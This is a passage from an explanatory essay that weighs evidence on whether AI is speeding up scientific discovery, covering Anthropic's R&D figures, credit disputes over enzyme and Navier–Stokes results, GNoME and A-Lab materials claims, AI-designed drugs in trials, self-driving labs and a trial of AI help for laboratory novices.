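Anthropic's own figures look more impressive. The company estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings and has an interest in the result, so other researchers would need to repeat the measurement before anyone relied on it. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't imply a great acceleration yet. If 26% of the work takes 26% of the time, then by the bottleneck formula, reducing that time to zero would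 make research 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

### Who discovered the enzymes?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have got part of the discovery from the group.

There is a similar dispute about Navier–Stokes. An academic who had been working on the problem with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The article also reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter criticising the companies' behaviour.

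These disputes matter for the central claim as well as for credit. The claim requires AI to make the contributions to invention that humans make. An AI that finishes work people had nearly completed is much weaker evidence of this than one that starts from the same published knowledge as everyone else. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, because the companies don't publish everything their models have read.

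### New materials, or old ones?

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying to make. DeepMind compared this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Laboratories working independently had already made 736 of the predicted crystals.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known crystals, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce to use. The chemists also objected to the word "materials", because a crystal counts as a material only if it does something useful, and GNoME predicted only whether a crystal would hold together.

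On the same day as DeepMind's announcement, researchers at Berkeley described the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and analyse the products with X-rays. They reported that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. A group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

They argued that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds in which two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The predictions had assumed that each kind of atom has its own positions, so a known disordered compound could be mistaken for a new ordered one. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, replied that its main aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the data better. The robots did carry out the work, so the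 episode supports a claim about automation but not the claim about discovery.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a 2024 study by one of its doctoral students. The study reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they used AI, a figure that economists and newspapers had repeated widely.

### Drugs in clinical trials

The term "AI-designed drug" can mean several things. Some companies use AI to choose which protein in the body to target, some to design a molecule, and some to find a new use for an existing drug.

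| Drug and disease | What AI or other computer methods did | Result in patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 2 (71 patients): after 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on a placebo |
| REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain | Found a possible use for a known compound | Phase 2 (62 patients): safe, but longer treatment showed no lasting benefit, and the company dropped it in 2025 |
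| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Simulated and ranked candidate molecules | Phase 3: clearly better than a placebo in two large trials |
| Baricitinib, for COVID-19 | Suggested an existing arthritis drug | Phase 3 (1,525 patients): missed its main goal, but 8% of patients died within 28 days, against 13% on a placebo |

Rentosertib is the best example of a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. Its phase 2 result is promising but uncertain, because the trial mainly tested safety and each group had fewer than 20 people. AI shortened the design stage, and the drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, went from starting the project to a molecule worth developing in about 18 months. The trials took roughly as long as usual, and the phase 2 results came almost four years later.

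Jayatunga and colleagues counted the drugs that AI-focused companies had taken through trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, which mostly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, a better rate than usual. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, only 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about the usual rate. With only ten drugs, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. One possible explanation is that AI is better at designing a molecule that behaves well in the body than at identifying which target matters in a disease. Amodei's hope for faster trials depends on drugs that work much better than today's, and these results don't yet show that AI can find them.

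### Robots and beginners in the laboratory

A self-driving laboratory combines robots with a program that chooses each experiment based on earlier results. In 2020 a group at the University of Liverpool described a robot that did 688 experiments in eight days, adjusting ten ingredients of a mixture that uses light to make hydrogen from water. The best mixture it found was six times as active as the starting mixtures.

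*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji et al., 2025) reviews studies that compared such programs with simpler ways of choosing experiments, like picking them at random. The typical program reached the same result with about a sixth of the experiments. That would save more than eight years on a project with ten years of experiments done one after another. But most of these studies involved adjusting a recipe whose ingredients people had already chosen, and in many projects the hard part is knowing what to adjust. A sixfold gain is also far less than forecasts of instant technology require.

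A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether AI could make up for people's lack of practical skill. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The main measure was completion of the core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group achieved.

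Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so they can't show that AI made anyone worse. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those available by late 2026. Still, advice good enough to score well on written tests did not turn beginners into competent experimenters, which is what Kelly would have expected.

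### Is progress fastest where a computer can check the answer?

A program that can test its own attempts can make thousands of them and keep the ones that work. Developers can use the same tests to train the next model. Aaronson finds the speed of progress alarming and hopes it will be a singularity only for the "little corner of the world that involves hard math problems".

Laboratories had already measured so many proteins that AlphaFold could check its predictions against an archive. This makes it a weaker counterexample to the pattern than it seems, even though proteins are physical objects. AI weather forecasting also relied on physical measurements that other people had already made and paid for.

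Baricitinib also got to patients quickly. An AI system identified it as a possible COVID-19 treatment in February 2020, and American regulators approved it for that use in May 2022. Doctors already knew how safe it was in people with arthritis, and the pandemic brought patients and money for trials.

Other cases point the opposite way. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues faced no physical delays, but the study's judges still rejected the research they produced. Lean could check a proof about P versus NP as easily as the others, but no AI had produced one by early December. A computer could instantly check whether GNoME's crystals would be stable, but chemists wanted to know whether they were new and useful.

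The materials cases and the Yang–Mills proof therefore both show that a quick check helps only if it tests what people want to know, and that someone has to make sure it does. Volunteers could certify the Riemann proof in a day because experts had already settled the formal statement. Nobody had done that for Yang–Mills, and five physicists took two weeks to decide what OpenAI's model had proved.

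The pattern doesn't support the claim that AI can't discover anything new. Landgrebe and Smith doubted that machine learning could handle cases unlike its training examples, but AI has proved open problems, and those proofs couldn't have been among the examples. They could object that Claude relied on Stepanov's method and OpenAI's model on Balaban's, but any human mathematician who solved the same problems would have done the same.
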